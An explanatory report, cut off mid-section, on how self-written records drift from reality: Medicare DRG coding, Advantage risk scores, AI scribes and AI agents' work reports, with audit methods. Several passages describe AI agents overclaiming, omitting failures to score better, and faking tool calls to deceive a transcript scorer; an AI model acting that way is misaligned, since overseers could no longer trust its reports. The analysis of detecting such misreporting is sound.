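# When AI writes the records that measure it: how far the records drift from reality, and which audits correct them

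## How a record comes to set its author's pay or score

Many payments and evaluations are based on records, which are written accounts of an event or a piece of work. Often the party that writes the record is also the one being paid or scored. A hospital lists the illnesses it treated, and an insurer pays according to the list. An employee fills in a self-assessment, and a manager who saw little of the year's work uses it to set the bonus. In the last few years, AI systems have taken over part of this writing. They draft doctors' notes, propose billing codes, and report on tasks they carried out themselves.

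Someone records an event, such as a doctor examining a patient, and a payer or evaluator who was not there then acts on the record. Because the payer has only the record to go by, two different accounts of the same examination can lead to different payments. Records have drifted from reality under this arrangement before. The best-known example is DRG creep, in which the recorded severity of hospital patients rises because of documentation and coding, not because patients are sicker.

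American health care is a good example of how a record sets its author's pay, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, publishes its payment rules, with figures to four decimal places.

### A hospital stay

Medicare pays most hospitals a price per stay that it fixes in advance. The price depends mainly on the stay's DRG (diagnosis-related group), a category of hospital stay that carries a fixed payment. When the patient goes home, the hospital's coders turn the chart into a list of codes: one principal diagnosis, which is the main problem that required a hospital bed, up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and up to 25 procedures. Software then sorts the stay into a DRG. The November 2025 revision of MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare,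 counts 346 basic categories for fiscal 2026. Medicare splits most of them in two or three, according to whether the secondary diagnoses include a complication or a major complication. (A "complication" here can also be an illness that the patient already had on arrival.)

Each DRG has a weight, which expresses how costly such patients are compared with the average patient. The payment is a base rate multiplied by the weight. For fiscal 2026 the base rate had two parts, $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, or $7,277 together. Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital*, a state pricing file that reprints the federal weights, lists three for simple pneumonia. For a hospital in an area with average wages and no special add-ons, they work out like this:

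| Secondary diagnoses on the claim | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No complication | 0.6285 | $4,574 |
| A complication | 0.8059 | $5,865 |
| A major complication | 1.3144 | $9,565 |

So one line among 24 can more than double the payment. Even a single word can change it. *Common MCCs CCs*, an undated hospital coding list, lists diastolic heart failure as a complication and *acute* diastolic heart failure as a major complication. If a doctor leaves out the word "acute" when recording a pneumonia patient's heart failure, the hospital receives $3,700 less.

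The split makes sense because pneumonia patients with heart failure cost more to treat, and a flat price would punish the hospitals that admit them. But the hospital that records the extra diagnosis also gains from it. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* (Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen, 2016) studied Norwegian hospitals under a similar scheme and measured the incentive as the price difference between the complicated and uncomplicated versions of a stay. The paper argues that a hospital that uses coding to move a stay to the higher price gains income at no extra cost.

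The case-mix index is the average of these payment weights across a hospital's or a programme's stays, and analysts read it as a measure of how sick the patients are. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, computes it from the DRGs that hospitals billed, according to CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026). A ward with ten pneumonia stays and no complications on any claim has an index of 0.6285. If the coders add acute diastolic heart failure to two of the ten claims, the index rises 22%, to 0.766. The increase is the same whether the two patients developed heart failure this year, had it all along, or never had it.

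CMS reissues the rates and weights every year. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* lists an operating rate of $6,848.98 and a capital rate of $540.03. These figures predate a correction notice that CMS issued in September. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) still divides simple pneumonia into three groups.

### A year in a private plan

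People on Medicare can join a private plan, under what is called Medicare Advantage, instead of the traditional government programme. The government pays the plan a yearly sum for each member, regardless of how much care the member uses. To keep plans from seeking out healthy members, CMS scales the sum by a risk score, which it computes from the member's recorded diagnoses, age and sex. An average member has a score of 1.

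*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, calculates the payment for a hypothetical Mr. Smith, aged 73, with diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member. The risk model assigns him 0.396 for his age and sex, 0.166 for diabetes with chronic complications, 0.360 for heart failure, and 0.112 for having both diseases, for a total of 1.034. (KFF prints the heart failure figure as 0.336, apparently in error, since only 0.360 produces its total.) CMS then divides the total by 1.067, which keeps the average score at 1 over time, and subtracts 5.9%, a cut Congress requires because it expected plans to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. Mr. Smith's final score is 0.912, so his plan receives $10,943.

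Then the plan reviews his old medical charts and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity. That adds 0.186, raising his final score to 1.076 and the payment to $12,911, nearly $2,000 more for the year. In KFF's example the diagnosis is correct, but Mr. Smith is no sicker than he was before the review, and the plan receives the extra payment whether or not anyone treats him for obesity.

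This is a problem because of how CMS values each diagnosis. It estimates the values from the claims of people in traditional Medicare, where, as KFF explains, doctors need to list only the diagnoses that support the service they are billing for. It then applies those values to members of private plans, which have a strong incentive to list every diagnosis. Plans can look for diagnoses through chart reviews, sometimes with AI tools, and through health questionnaires. From 2027, CMS will ignore a diagnosis from a chart review unless the plan can link it to an encounter with a provider.

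### An office visit

When a patient returns to a doctor's office, the doctor bills the visit at one of five levels (codes 99211 to 99215), and higher levels pay more. In AAO's *Evaluation & Management (E/M) Services*, a billing guide for physicians, level 3 corresponds to medical decisions of low complexity or 20 minutes of the doctor's time, level 4 to moderate complexity or 30 minutes, and level 5 to high complexity or 40 minutes. The doctor's note has to support the level billed.

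Doctors may use either measure and may switch between visits to whichever is more advantageous, according to Noridian's *Evaluation and Management (E/M)*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims. Until 2021 the rules counted the items a doctor had documented. They now depend on the doctor's reasoning, so the wording of the note matters more.

Suppose a visit lasts 25 minutes and the doctor raises the dose of a blood pressure drug. Billed by time, the visit is level 3. If the note records that the patient's pressure was above target and that the doctor changed the prescription for that reason, the decision can count as moderately complex, and the visit becomes level 4. If the note has only "hypertension, continue medication", the visit stays at level 3. AAPC's *Part B Coding Coach*, a column for medical coders from before the 2021 rules, put the two prices at about $73 and $108.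 Those prices are out of date, but they give a sense of the difference, which was $35, or nearly 50% more, for the same 25 minutes. A record can also leave its author underpaid, and the column was urging doctors to stop billing too low.

### How AI systems produce these records

An AI scribe is software that drafts the clinical note from the conversation during a medical visit. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note covering the complaint, history, findings, assessment, and plan. A twenty-minute conversation contains far more than any note, and a patient's passing remark about poor sleep may become a listed problem or be left out. The clinician can change anything in the draft before signing it. Once signed, the note counts as the clinician's own account, even where the wording is the software's.

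The clinic keeps the signed note. Its own policy and its contract with the vendor determine whether it also keeps the audio, the transcript and the unedited draft. Privacy is a decent reason to delete a recording of a medical conversation, but without the recording, a later reviewer has little to compare the note with except other notes. If the draft is gone too, nobody can tell which sentences the clinician wrote and which the clinician accepted from the draft.

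An AI coding tool reads the medical record and proposes billable diagnoses or codes. It may point a coder to a laboratory value that suggests kidney disease, or prompt the doctor to specify whether heart failure was acute. A coder or clinician usually accepts or rejects each proposal, though some organisations let the software handle simple claims alone. The claim and the chart are kept, but a list of rejected proposals may not be. The tool never observes the patient and works only from the chart, which may include notes drafted by an AI scribe, so it inherits any errors the chart contains.

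Clinics have a financial reason to want both products. Fuller notes let providers code more visits as complex, and complex visits pay more, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute held with health systems, insurers and developers. Insurers have responded with their own algorithms, which look for high-level visit codes that the documentation doesn't seem to support. Because these algorithms check the code against the note, they can't detect a note that describes more than happened in the visit.

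An AI agent produces another kind of record, the work report. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. It works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. At the end, the agent usually writes the report, which is its own account of what it did on the task. For example, it might write that it found the fault, changed two files and ran the tests, and that all of them passed.

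Nobody has to sign a work report, and the user often reads it exactly as the agent wrote it. The surrounding software, rather than the agent, can write an execution log that lists the agent's actions. If the agent reports that the tests passed but the log contains no command that ran them, the report is wrong, and anyone with the log can find that out. This check works only if the operator saves the log where the agent cannot alter it. Even then, the log can show that the agent opened a document, but not that the agent summarized it well.

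### Whom the reward reaches

AI scribes and coding tools record care given by people, and Medicare pays the hospital, practice or plan that uses them. A paid claim does not by itself change how the software writes the next note, so any pressure towards better-paid records has to come through people. An executive may pick the product that raised revenue elsewhere, a vendor may tune the product to win that sale, or a tired doctor may accept a suggested diagnosis. A clinician's name is on the note, and the organisation is responsible for the claim.

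An agent's report on its own work may be used to evaluate or train that agent, so what it writes can directly affect its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train such models, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, two attempts might end in the same broken program, with a grader who reads only the reports. If one report mentions that a test still fails and gets 4 out of 10, while the other omits the failure and gets 8, training shifts the model towards leaving out failures, although no one chose that outcome.

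The strength of this effect depends on what the grader looks at. If the grader runs the program against tests that the agent cannot alter, and scores only the result, the wording of the report doesn't affect the score. The score depends entirely on the wording when the grader is a person or another model that sees only the report. Many arrangements fall in between.

The distinction between AI that writes about human care and AI that writes about its own work is also not always clear. A scribe vendor might train its model on which drafts doctors sign without changes. The scribe is then rewarded, in a sense, for pleasing the doctor and only indirectly for raising the bill. A company might charge its customers for each support request that its agent marks as solved. That agent is reporting on its own work, but the company receives the money, much as a hospital does.

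These differences limit how far findings from Medicare apply to AI agents. Hospital figures show how organisations respond to prices over several years, with some oversight from lawyers and auditors. Training can put a model through an enormous number of graded attempts without that delay or oversight, so a percentage from one setting doesn't predict the other. Both settings still share a problem, because someone pays or assigns a score based on an account from a party with a stake in the result. The agent's evaluator does have one advantage over Medicare. Every action an agent takes through its tools already passes through software that can keep a copy, while what happens between a doctor and a patient is mostly lost unless someone records it.

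## What counts as drift between record and reality

The gap is the difference between a record's content and reality at one moment. If a clinic has 100 patients with kidney disease and its charts list 40 of them, the gap is 60 patients. Drift is the part of a record's change over time that no change in reality explains. If the charts list 80 patients a year later and the clinic still has the same 100, the whole rise is drift, even though the gap has shrunk to 20. A record can drift towards the truth or away from it, so people who agree that AI has changed medical records can still disagree about whether it has made them worse.

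### Three ways for a count to double

Let *p* be the true frequency of a condition, *s* the share of true cases that the record lists, and *f* the share of non-cases that it lists anyway. The frequency in the record is then

r = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts the true entries and the second the false ones. Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect diagnostic tests, where *s* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* its specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves it for the true frequency, which in these symbols is p = (r − f) / (s − f). The formula fails when *s* equals *f*, because the record then lists sick and healthy people at the same rate and carries no information about the disease.

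A payer looking at claims sees only *r*. If *r* goes up, *p* may have risen, which is a true change, or the rise may come from one of two kinds of drift. Fuller recording is a rise in *s*, which happens when records start to include true things that used to go unrecorded. Overstatement is a rise in *f*, which happens when records include more things that the evidence does not support.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients have a condition, and their doctors record 40% of the true cases and no false ones. The record lists 40 patients, or 4%. The next year it lists 80. Each of these explanations fits:

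| | First year | Fuller recording | Overstatement | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency (*p*) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of true cases listed (*s*) | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-cases listed (*f*) | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Patients listed | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Listed patients who have the condition | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Unlisted patients who have it | 60 of 960 | 20 of 920 | 60 of 920 | 120 of 920 |

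An auditor who examines the 80 listed patients will catch overstatement, because half of the entries are false. This kind of audit measures what *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the positive predictive value, the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease. But under both fuller recording and true change, all 80 entries are correct, so the auditor can't tell whether the patients got sicker.

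To find out, the auditor has to look at patients whom the record does not list as having the condition. In a random sample of 300 of them, about 7 would have the condition if recording had become fuller, and about 39 if the disease had spread. A similar sample in the first year would have contained about 19. This check takes more work, since most of the charts will show no sign of the condition. A chart review can also find only what somebody wrote down, so if a patient was never tested, the auditor needs an examination or a blood sample.

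Totals can also mislead. Under both fuller recording and overstatement, the record lists 80 patients when 100 are sick, so it is 20 short. Those 20 missing patients are the only errors under fuller recording, but under overstatement the record is wrong about 100 people because it misses 60 sick patients and lists 40 healthy people. Under true change, the gap between the recorded and actual totals grows from 60 patients to 120 without any drift.

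In practice, several of these things change together. A workable rule is to estimate what the record would have listed if recording habits had stayed the same, and to count everything beyond that as drift. If the true frequency rises from 10% to 12% while the share of cases listed rises from 40% to 60%, the recorded frequency rises from 4% to 7.2%. Under the old habits it would have reached 4.8%, so 0.8 percentage points of the rise are true change and 2.4 are drift.

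The same arithmetic can compare two groups in the same period. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) cites work by Kronick and colleagues, who found obesity 96% more often in private plans' payment data than in traditional Medicare's. *Prevalence of Chronic Medical Conditions Among Medicare Advantage and Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Oseran, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two populations using physical examinations and laboratory tests of 2,446 older people from a national survey, rather than claims. It found obesity in 41.1% of private plan members and 40.6% of people in traditional Medicare. The margin of error was about six points either way, far too small to explain the 96% difference in the payment data.

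So *p* was about the same in both groups, and nearly all of the difference must come from *s* or *f*. This is slightly uncertain because the survey could not compare how severe the obesity was. Diabetes was more common in private plans (33.3% against 26.3%), so they ought to record more of it. The survey still can't separate fuller recording from overstatement. AJMC (2025), a managed care journal, quotes the researchers asking for more work on that question.

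### Whether fuller recording is an error

With fuller recording, every new entry is true, and a doctor who opens the chart is better informed. But the trend is misleading, because recorded cases have doubled among patients who are no sicker. The payer may also pay too much if it set its prices when doctors were recording less.

Medicare bases its prices for private plans on traditional Medicare claims, which leave out many illnesses. According to MedPAC, treating the unlisted illnesses still costs money, and the pricing model attributes that money to other things, such as the patient's age or other diagnoses. The prices for those other things are therefore too high.

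Suppose the condition in the example adds $3,000 a year to the cost of a patient's care. The 100 sick patients then cost an extra $300,000, but the record lists only 40 of them. The other 60 are among the 960 unlisted patients and raise that group's average cost by $187.50. A payer that sets prices from these data will add $187.50 for every patient, listed or not, and another $2,812.50 for each recorded diagnosis. These additions total $300,000, so the payer covers the full extra cost of the disease even though the record misses most of the cases.

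Then a plan with the same 1,000 patients records 80 of the 100 cases. At the same prices it receives $412,500, which is 37.5% too much, even though every diagnosis it recorded is correct. The small sum paid for every patient already covered the cases that used to go unrecorded, so the payer is now largely paying for 40 of them a second time. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* states the assumption that fails here, which is that private plan members have the same underlying health as people in traditional Medicare with the same diagnoses on file. A patient with few recorded diagnoses is more likely to have few illnesses in a plan that searches its charts than in traditional Medicare, where other illnesses often go unrecorded.

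If the 40 new diagnoses were false, the plan would receive the same $412,500. This is why MedPAC can say that payment rates are too high "regardless of the causes", and why PHTI warned after its workshop that AI-assisted coding would raise costs "even if accurate". But if the disease had really spread to 200 patients, their care would cost $600,000 and the plan would be $187,500 short. A payer that cuts its prices whenever the count rises would make that shortfall worse.

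Providers reply that they were underpaid before, and that AI tools only help them collect money the rules always allowed. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, write that busy clinicians leave out long-standing conditions, understate the complexity of their decisions, and skip the specific wording that coding rules require. More codes therefore don't necessarily mean upcoding, which is assigning a better-paid code than the patient's condition or care supports. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* adds that some providers may have coded too low out of fear of the False Claims Act, the federal law against billing the government falsely.

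For a single bill this is often right, but it doesn't follow that providers as a group were underpaid. In the example, the payer covered the full $300,000 even though the record missed 60 of the 100 patients, because the prices took the missing diagnoses into account. The underpaid providers are those who recorded a smaller share of their cases than the providers whose claims set the prices. A plan that had listed only 20 of its 100 cases would have received $243,750 for $300,000 worth of care. PHTI makes the related point that accurate coding could move money towards providers whose patients have more complex needs.

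Hospitals also argue that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But that index comes from hospitals' own coding, so it is another *r* and can't show whether patients are sicker. The association also argues that the population is ageing and that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, leaving the harder ones in hospital. These arguments are better because they concern *p* directly.

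Most participants in PHTI's workshop favoured adjusting prices. In the example, a payer that recalculates its prices from records listing 80 cases will again pay $300,000 in total. But a plan that still lists 40 of its 100 cases would now receive only about $183,000. Dai and colleagues expect this to happen to late adopters of AI scribes, who would face lower base rates with none of the earlier gains. PHTI notes that the hospitals without such tools tend to be small, rural or independent.

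Fuller recording improves the record but makes the existing price inaccurate. It is worth measuring separately from overstatement because fuller recording calls for a new price, while overstatement calls for removing the entry.

### What drift is not

Random error can produce a gap without producing drift. Suppose coders miss 10% of true cases and wrongly add the condition to 1% of healthy patients, year after year. If 10% of patients have the condition, the record will show 9.9%, which is close to the true figure even though the record is wrong about 19 patients in every 1,000. The trend in the record will follow the trend in the disease fairly well until the error rates change, which is when drift begins.

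Fabrication by a language model, often called hallucination, is one cause of false entries. An AI scribe might add a medication that nobody mentioned. If it does so at a steady rate, the gap between record and reality stays constant. Drift appears when the rate of false entries changes, for example when a clinic switches from typed notes to AI drafts. Fabrication can also lower a bill, for instance if the software invents a normal finding. For AI agents, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) separates hallucination from overclaiming by the evidence used to check each. A checker compares a hallucination with the input or general knowledge, and an overclaim with the agent's own tool records, which were already available to the model.

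Drift, unlike fraud, does not require intent. The literature on hospital payment has never quite settled whether DRG creep does. Anthun and colleagues quote two definitions. Simborg's, from 1981, calls it "a deliberate and systematic shift" in the reported case mix, while the Norwegian health directorate's refers only to more complete coding that raises the case-mix index. The researchers could not separate the two in their own data from more than three million hospital stays, and they add that registry data can never show whether a hospital upcoded on purpose.

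Leaving intent out of the definition matters more when software writes the records. Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely to explain the higher billing levels it found at six health systems, because it would require some kind of conspiracy among unrelated organisations or their vendors. This is a reasonable argument against fraud, but it doesn't rule out overstatement, because a product that records slightly more than each conversation supports will do so in every clinic that buys it, without any conspiracy.

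A private plan can also gain by attracting people who cost less than their diagnoses predict, which MedPAC calls favourable selection. For example, two people may both have correctly recorded diabetes, but one sees a doctor twice a year and the other every month. A plan that enrols the first does better, even though its records contain no error. MedPAC estimates this effect separately from the effect of coding.

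Tampering with a measuring device differs from writing a flattering record because it falsifies the evidence used to check the record. A seller who winds back a worn car's odometer, for example, stops buyers from using it to check the claim that the car is "lightly used". An AI agent's execution log serves the same purpose as the odometer, and if the log is false in the same way as the agent's report, an auditor who compares the two will find no gap. Smyth and colleagues mention an incident, documented by the evaluation organisation METR, in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

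### Hard cases

**One laboratory value.** A hospital patient has a single blood sodium result of 134, where the laboratory's normal range begins at 135. Doctors often mention a mildly low sodium in a note and never code it, as Dashevsky (2026), in *How AI Documentation Tools Are Making Upcoding Worse*, points out, and AI tools now search charts for such mentions. The number is true. Whether the patient has hyponatraemia, the diagnosis of low sodium, depends on the rule that one applies. American coding guidelines let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis only if it affected the patient's care, for example because staff treated or monitored it. A strict auditor would call the new entry overstatement, and a lenient one would call it fuller recording. (Anaemia diagnoses raise the same difficulty.)

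Both auditors should still agree on the total drift. If patients' blood sodium levels are the same as last year's and the number of hyponatraemia codes has doubled, the whole increase is drift under either rule, and the auditors disagree only about how to split it between the two kinds. Applying one rule to last year's charts and the other to this year's would ruin the measurement.

Missing evidence makes drift harder to identify. *A retrospective multi-site examination of chronic kidney disease using longitudinal laboratory results* compared diagnosis codes with laboratory data at three institutions. Between 11% and 49% of the patients had a code for kidney disease but no laboratory result within the institution to support it. Other patients had results that pointed to kidney disease but no code. Many of the patients with unsupported codes may have been tested elsewhere, so an auditor who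 treated every such code as false would have overestimated how much the records overstated the disease, perhaps badly.

**An examination that nobody performed.** A note that records "lungs clear" counts as overstatement if the doctor never listened to the patient's lungs, because it describes an examination that didn't take place. This is true even if the lungs are healthy and the phrase adds nothing to the bill.

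It can be hard to prove that a note records something that didn't happen. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. This would work well for a symptom the patient supposedly described, but less well for an examination. A doctor can listen to someone's lungs without saying a word, so silence on the recording doesn't show that the examination never happened.

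**Files that an agent "reviewed" but only searched.** Suppose an agent runs a keyword search over forty files, sees one matching line from each, and reports that it reviewed them all. In their file-review experiment, Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched if a tool gave the model at least one line that appears in no other file. A search result is enough, but the file's name alone is not. By that rule, the agent touched every file, and its report is not an overclaim.

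The rule is deliberately generous, so the resulting count is low. "Reviewed" is vague, but most users would take it to mean more than seeing one line of a long file. If the report had claimed that the agent read every file in full, that claim would have conflicted with the log but still passed the experiment's scoring.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence, and they warn that the second kind may still be true. For example, an agent that writes "the fix works" after testing one case out of five has gone beyond its evidence, though the fix may work. Both kinds count as overstatement, but only a claim that the execution log contradicts is an overclaim, so a count of overclaims will usually miss some of the overstatement.

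**A report can mislead by omission even when everything in it is true.** An agent receives ten files to check, opens three, and accurately describes its findings in those three, but never mentions the other seven. The report contains no overclaim because every sentence is true and consistent with the log. Smyth and colleagues call this an omission and group it with overclaims as misleading. If the agent had disclosed the seven unread files, they would have called the disclosure an admission, which they do not count against the agent. Yang and colleagues likewise allow that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately.

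The formula covers this case if the "condition" is the agent's failure to open a required file. The agent failed to open seven of the ten files and its report lists none of these failures, so *s* is zero and the gap is seven files. If earlier versions of the agent usually disclosed such failures and newer ones don't, *s* has fallen, and that is also drift, even though the record now lists fewer failures. The incentive is also the opposite of Medicare's, because a hospital loses money when it leaves out a diagnosis, whereas an agent may score better when it leaves out a failure. An auditor who checks only the statements in the agent's report will never find the omitted failures.

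## DRG creep: how much of the rise in hospital severity came from recording

Donald Simborg named DRG creep in a short 1981 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, "DRG creep: a new hospital-acquired disease". He was describing deliberate changes in recording. Medicare did not yet pay by DRG, so the article was a prediction as far as Medicare was concerned.

Medicare switched to DRG payment in October 1983, and the way it set the first prices made some creep almost certain. It based the DRG weights on a sample of 1981 cases, according to the *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), an audit by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General. In 1981 Medicare still reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so it mattered little which codes they chose. Once the codes determined payment, hospitals had a reason to record what they used to leave out, but Medicare had based its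 prices on the less complete records.

The inspector general used "DRG creep" to mean only improper influence on coding, and called it "optimizing" when a hospital picked the better-paid of two defensible principal diagnoses. Studies that count only improper codes will find less drift than studies that count every change in recording, which explains some of the disagreements in this literature.

### The first three years

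By 1984 the case-mix index was 8.4% higher than in 1981, and Medicare was paying more per patient than it had projected. In *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Carter and Ginsburg (1985) used Medicare bills from both years and a separate database of discharge abstracts to split the rise into parts. The ageing of Medicare's hospital patients explained none of it. Changes in medical practice explained 2.1 percentage points. For example, moving simple operations out of hospital raises the average severity of the cases that remain. Carter and Ginsburg attributed the remaining 6.2 points, about three quarters of the rise, to documentation and coding.

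The coding figure is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes any error in them. The period was also too short to show whether hospitals had adjusted their coding once to the new rules or would keep changing it. The index kept rising, from 1.1389 in fiscal 1984 to 1.1739 in 1985 and 1.2066 in preliminary data for 1986, or about 3% a year, according to the inspector general. But sicker patients would also raise the index, so learning more about the cause required reading patients' charts.

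### How re-abstraction works

Re-abstraction means having independent coders code a sample of charts again, under one fixed standard. The inspector general's audit of stays from late 1984 and early 1985 went like this:

1. The auditors drew a random sample of 239 hospitals and then of stays within them, and obtained 7,050 complete charts. A few hospitals cooperated only after a subpoena.
2. Clerks taped over the hospital's codes so that the new coders could not see them.
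3. A trained coder read each chart and coded the diagnoses and procedures that it supported, ignoring marginal problems and honest differences of judgement. Medicare's own software then turned the codes into a DRG.
4. If the new DRG differed from the one Medicare had paid, a physician who did not know the assigned codes reviewed the chart.
5. A different coder recoded 5% of the sample blind, to check that two people reading the same chart would agree.

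This gives the gap for one period. To measure drift, the coders need charts from two periods and must apply the same standard to both. Suppose the hospitals' codes give an index of 1.200 in the first year and 1.236 in the second, while independent coders get 1.190 and 1.208 from the same charts. The hospitals' index rose by 0.036, but the coders' index rose by 0.018, which is the true change. The other 0.018 is drift, because the gap between the two indexes grew from 0.010 to 0.028.

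In re-abstraction, the independent coders see only the chart. If doctors start writing "acute" beside heart failure that they would have described more loosely a year earlier, the coders will code that word too, and the change will count as sicker patients. Re-abstraction can therefore detect drift between the chart and the claim, but not between the patient and the chart, where any drift from an AI scribe would arise.

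Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index is DRG Creep?*, re-abstracted a nationally representative sample of 7,887 Medicare charts to explain the rise in the case mix index between 1986 and 1987. About two thirds of the rise was true change. Most of the remaining third came from more complete coding, and some came from changes to the Grouper, the software that sorts stays into DRGs. Medicare revises the Grouper every year, so the index can change even if patients and coding stay the same. In fiscal 1988, it stopped using "age over 69" to sort patients into DRGs, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update*. The 1986–87 rise cost Medicare an extra $1 billion, and Carter and colleagues thought the patients' complexity justified most of it.

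Recording appeared to be a bigger problem the next year. In *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991) attributed only half of the 3.3% rise in recorded severity between 1987 and 1988 to patients who needed more care. The whole rise cost $1.5 billion. The researchers also found that hospitals had changed their coding relative to a consistent standard.

Recording accounted for three quarters of the rise in 1981–84, a third in 1986–87 and half in 1987–88. The shares vary partly because the patients changed by different amounts. Recording added about two points a year to the index between 1981 and 1984, and a little over one and a half between 1987 and 1988. For 1986–87, a rough conversion gives a rise of a little over 2%, with about 0.7 points from recording, if a billion dollars corresponded to about the same rise as it did a year later. Only in the first period did records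 go from hardly affecting payment to determining it. The methods also err in opposite directions. Treating the remainder as recording can misclassify true changes that nobody identified, while re-abstraction counts fuller notes by doctors as true change.

### Which way the errors leaned

The inspector general's audit found that the hospital's DRG was wrong for 20.8% of stays, and that 61.7% of the errors favoured the hospital (Hsia, Krushat and Fagan 1988). Studies from before DRG payment had found more errors, but those errors had not favoured hospitals.

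Some of these errors came only from listing correct diagnoses in the wrong order. In one of the inspector general's examples, a patient with chronic lung disease enters the hospital for treatment of acute bronchitis. The rules require the bronchitis to be listed first, which gives the stay a weight of 0.7996. Listing the lung disease first raises the weight by 30%, to 1.0412.

Hsia and colleagues calculated that errors raised the average hospital's case-mix index by 1.9%. The HHS Office of Inspector General used the same audit to estimate the overpayment at 1.3%, and it reported that correction lowered the index from 1.0878 to 1.0720, a difference of 1.5%. Part of the discrepancy may arise because averaging by hospital gives more weight to small hospitals, which made the most errors.

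All of these figures are far below the 6.2 points that Carter and Ginsburg attributed to recording, but the audit counted only codes that the chart did not support. If errors roughly cancelled out before DRG payment, as the earlier studies suggest, overstatement would account for between a fifth and a third of the early drift, and fuller recording for the rest. This estimate is approximate because the two studies used different methods and cover slightly different periods.

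A follow-up by Hsia (1992) examined 2,451 charts from 1988. The error rate had fallen to 14.7%, and 50.7% of the errors favoured the hospital, which is no different from chance. Errors worth about $2.6 billion in each direction nearly cancelled out. Of the two main sources of error, doctors writing down the wrong diagnosis or procedure still tended to cost the hospital money (57% of those errors), while billing departments putting the diagnoses in the wrong order still tended to earn it money (two thirds). Hsia suggested that doctors were more careful because they had to sign a statement that the diagnoses were correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because doctors were already signing such a statement in 1985.

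The inspector general announced this result under the heading "DRG creep eliminated", while RAND attributed half of that year's 3.3% rise to recording. Both findings can be right. Each of the inspector general's audits compared claims with charts under the coding conventions of its time, with a different contractor doing the coding each time, whereas RAND held the standard constant. If hospitals code more fully and the accepted standard for complete coding rises too, an audit of errors will find no overpayment while the index continues to drift. The 1988 audit also had a margin of error of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a modest overpayment.

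### The 2008 revision

Medicare gave hospitals a new reason to document complications in fiscal 2008, when it began replacing its 538 DRGs with 745 that depended more heavily on severity. It expected hospitals to change their coding in response. According to the American Hospital Association (2007), Medicare planned to offset the effect by cutting its rates in advance, by 1.2% in 2008 and by 1.8% in each of the next two years. Congress then reduced the first cut to 0.6%, according to a CMS notice, and the second to 0.9%.

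These cuts were too small. MedPAC (2010) and CMS separately estimated that changes in documentation and coding had raised payments by 2.5% in 2008 alone. They mainly compared two national case-mix indexes computed from the 2008 claims, one using the new DRGs and one using the old. The law required CMS to set the new weights so that the revision by itself would not change total payments. If the 2008 claims still scored higher under the new DRGs, hospitals had probably begun recording details that raised payments only under the new DRGs. Both indexes cover the same patients, so a general rise in illness would raise both and leave the difference between them about the same. A real increase in only the complications that the new system paid for could still distort the result.

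MedPAC (2011) found that hospitals were still changing their documentation in 2010, though the additional effect was smaller than before. By then, documentation changes had raised payments by 4.5% to 4.7%. MedPAC estimated the overpayments for 2008 and 2009 at $6.0 billion to $6.9 billion.

In a letter quoted in ACDIS's *House urges CMS to mitigate coding reduction, MedPac says stay the course*, MedPAC's chairman, Glenn Hackbarth, wrote that the new documentation measured severity more accurately but raised payments without any real increase in severity. MedPAC did not accuse hospitals of inventing illnesses, but it wanted to recover the extra money they were paid because of fuller recording.

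Hospitals replied that their patients really were getting sicker. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS pressed to reduce $3.7 billion coding offset for FY 2011* reported that three hospital and medical college associations objected to how CMS measured coding changes when it proposed to recover 2.9% of payments in 2011, or $3.7 billion. *Trends in Case-Mix in the Medicare Population* (Deb, 2010), a study presented to the same associations, found that the Medicare population's burden of disease rose steadily on three measures, from 2000 or 2002 to 2007. Two of the measures came from hospital discharge records, so hospital coding could have driven them. The third came from a household survey covering all kinds of care and is reasonable evidence against CMS's suggestion that true severity had recently declined. But the data end before the revision took effect, and a gradual rise in illness would not explain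 why the same claims scored higher under one set of DRGs than under the other.

### From 2011 to 2019

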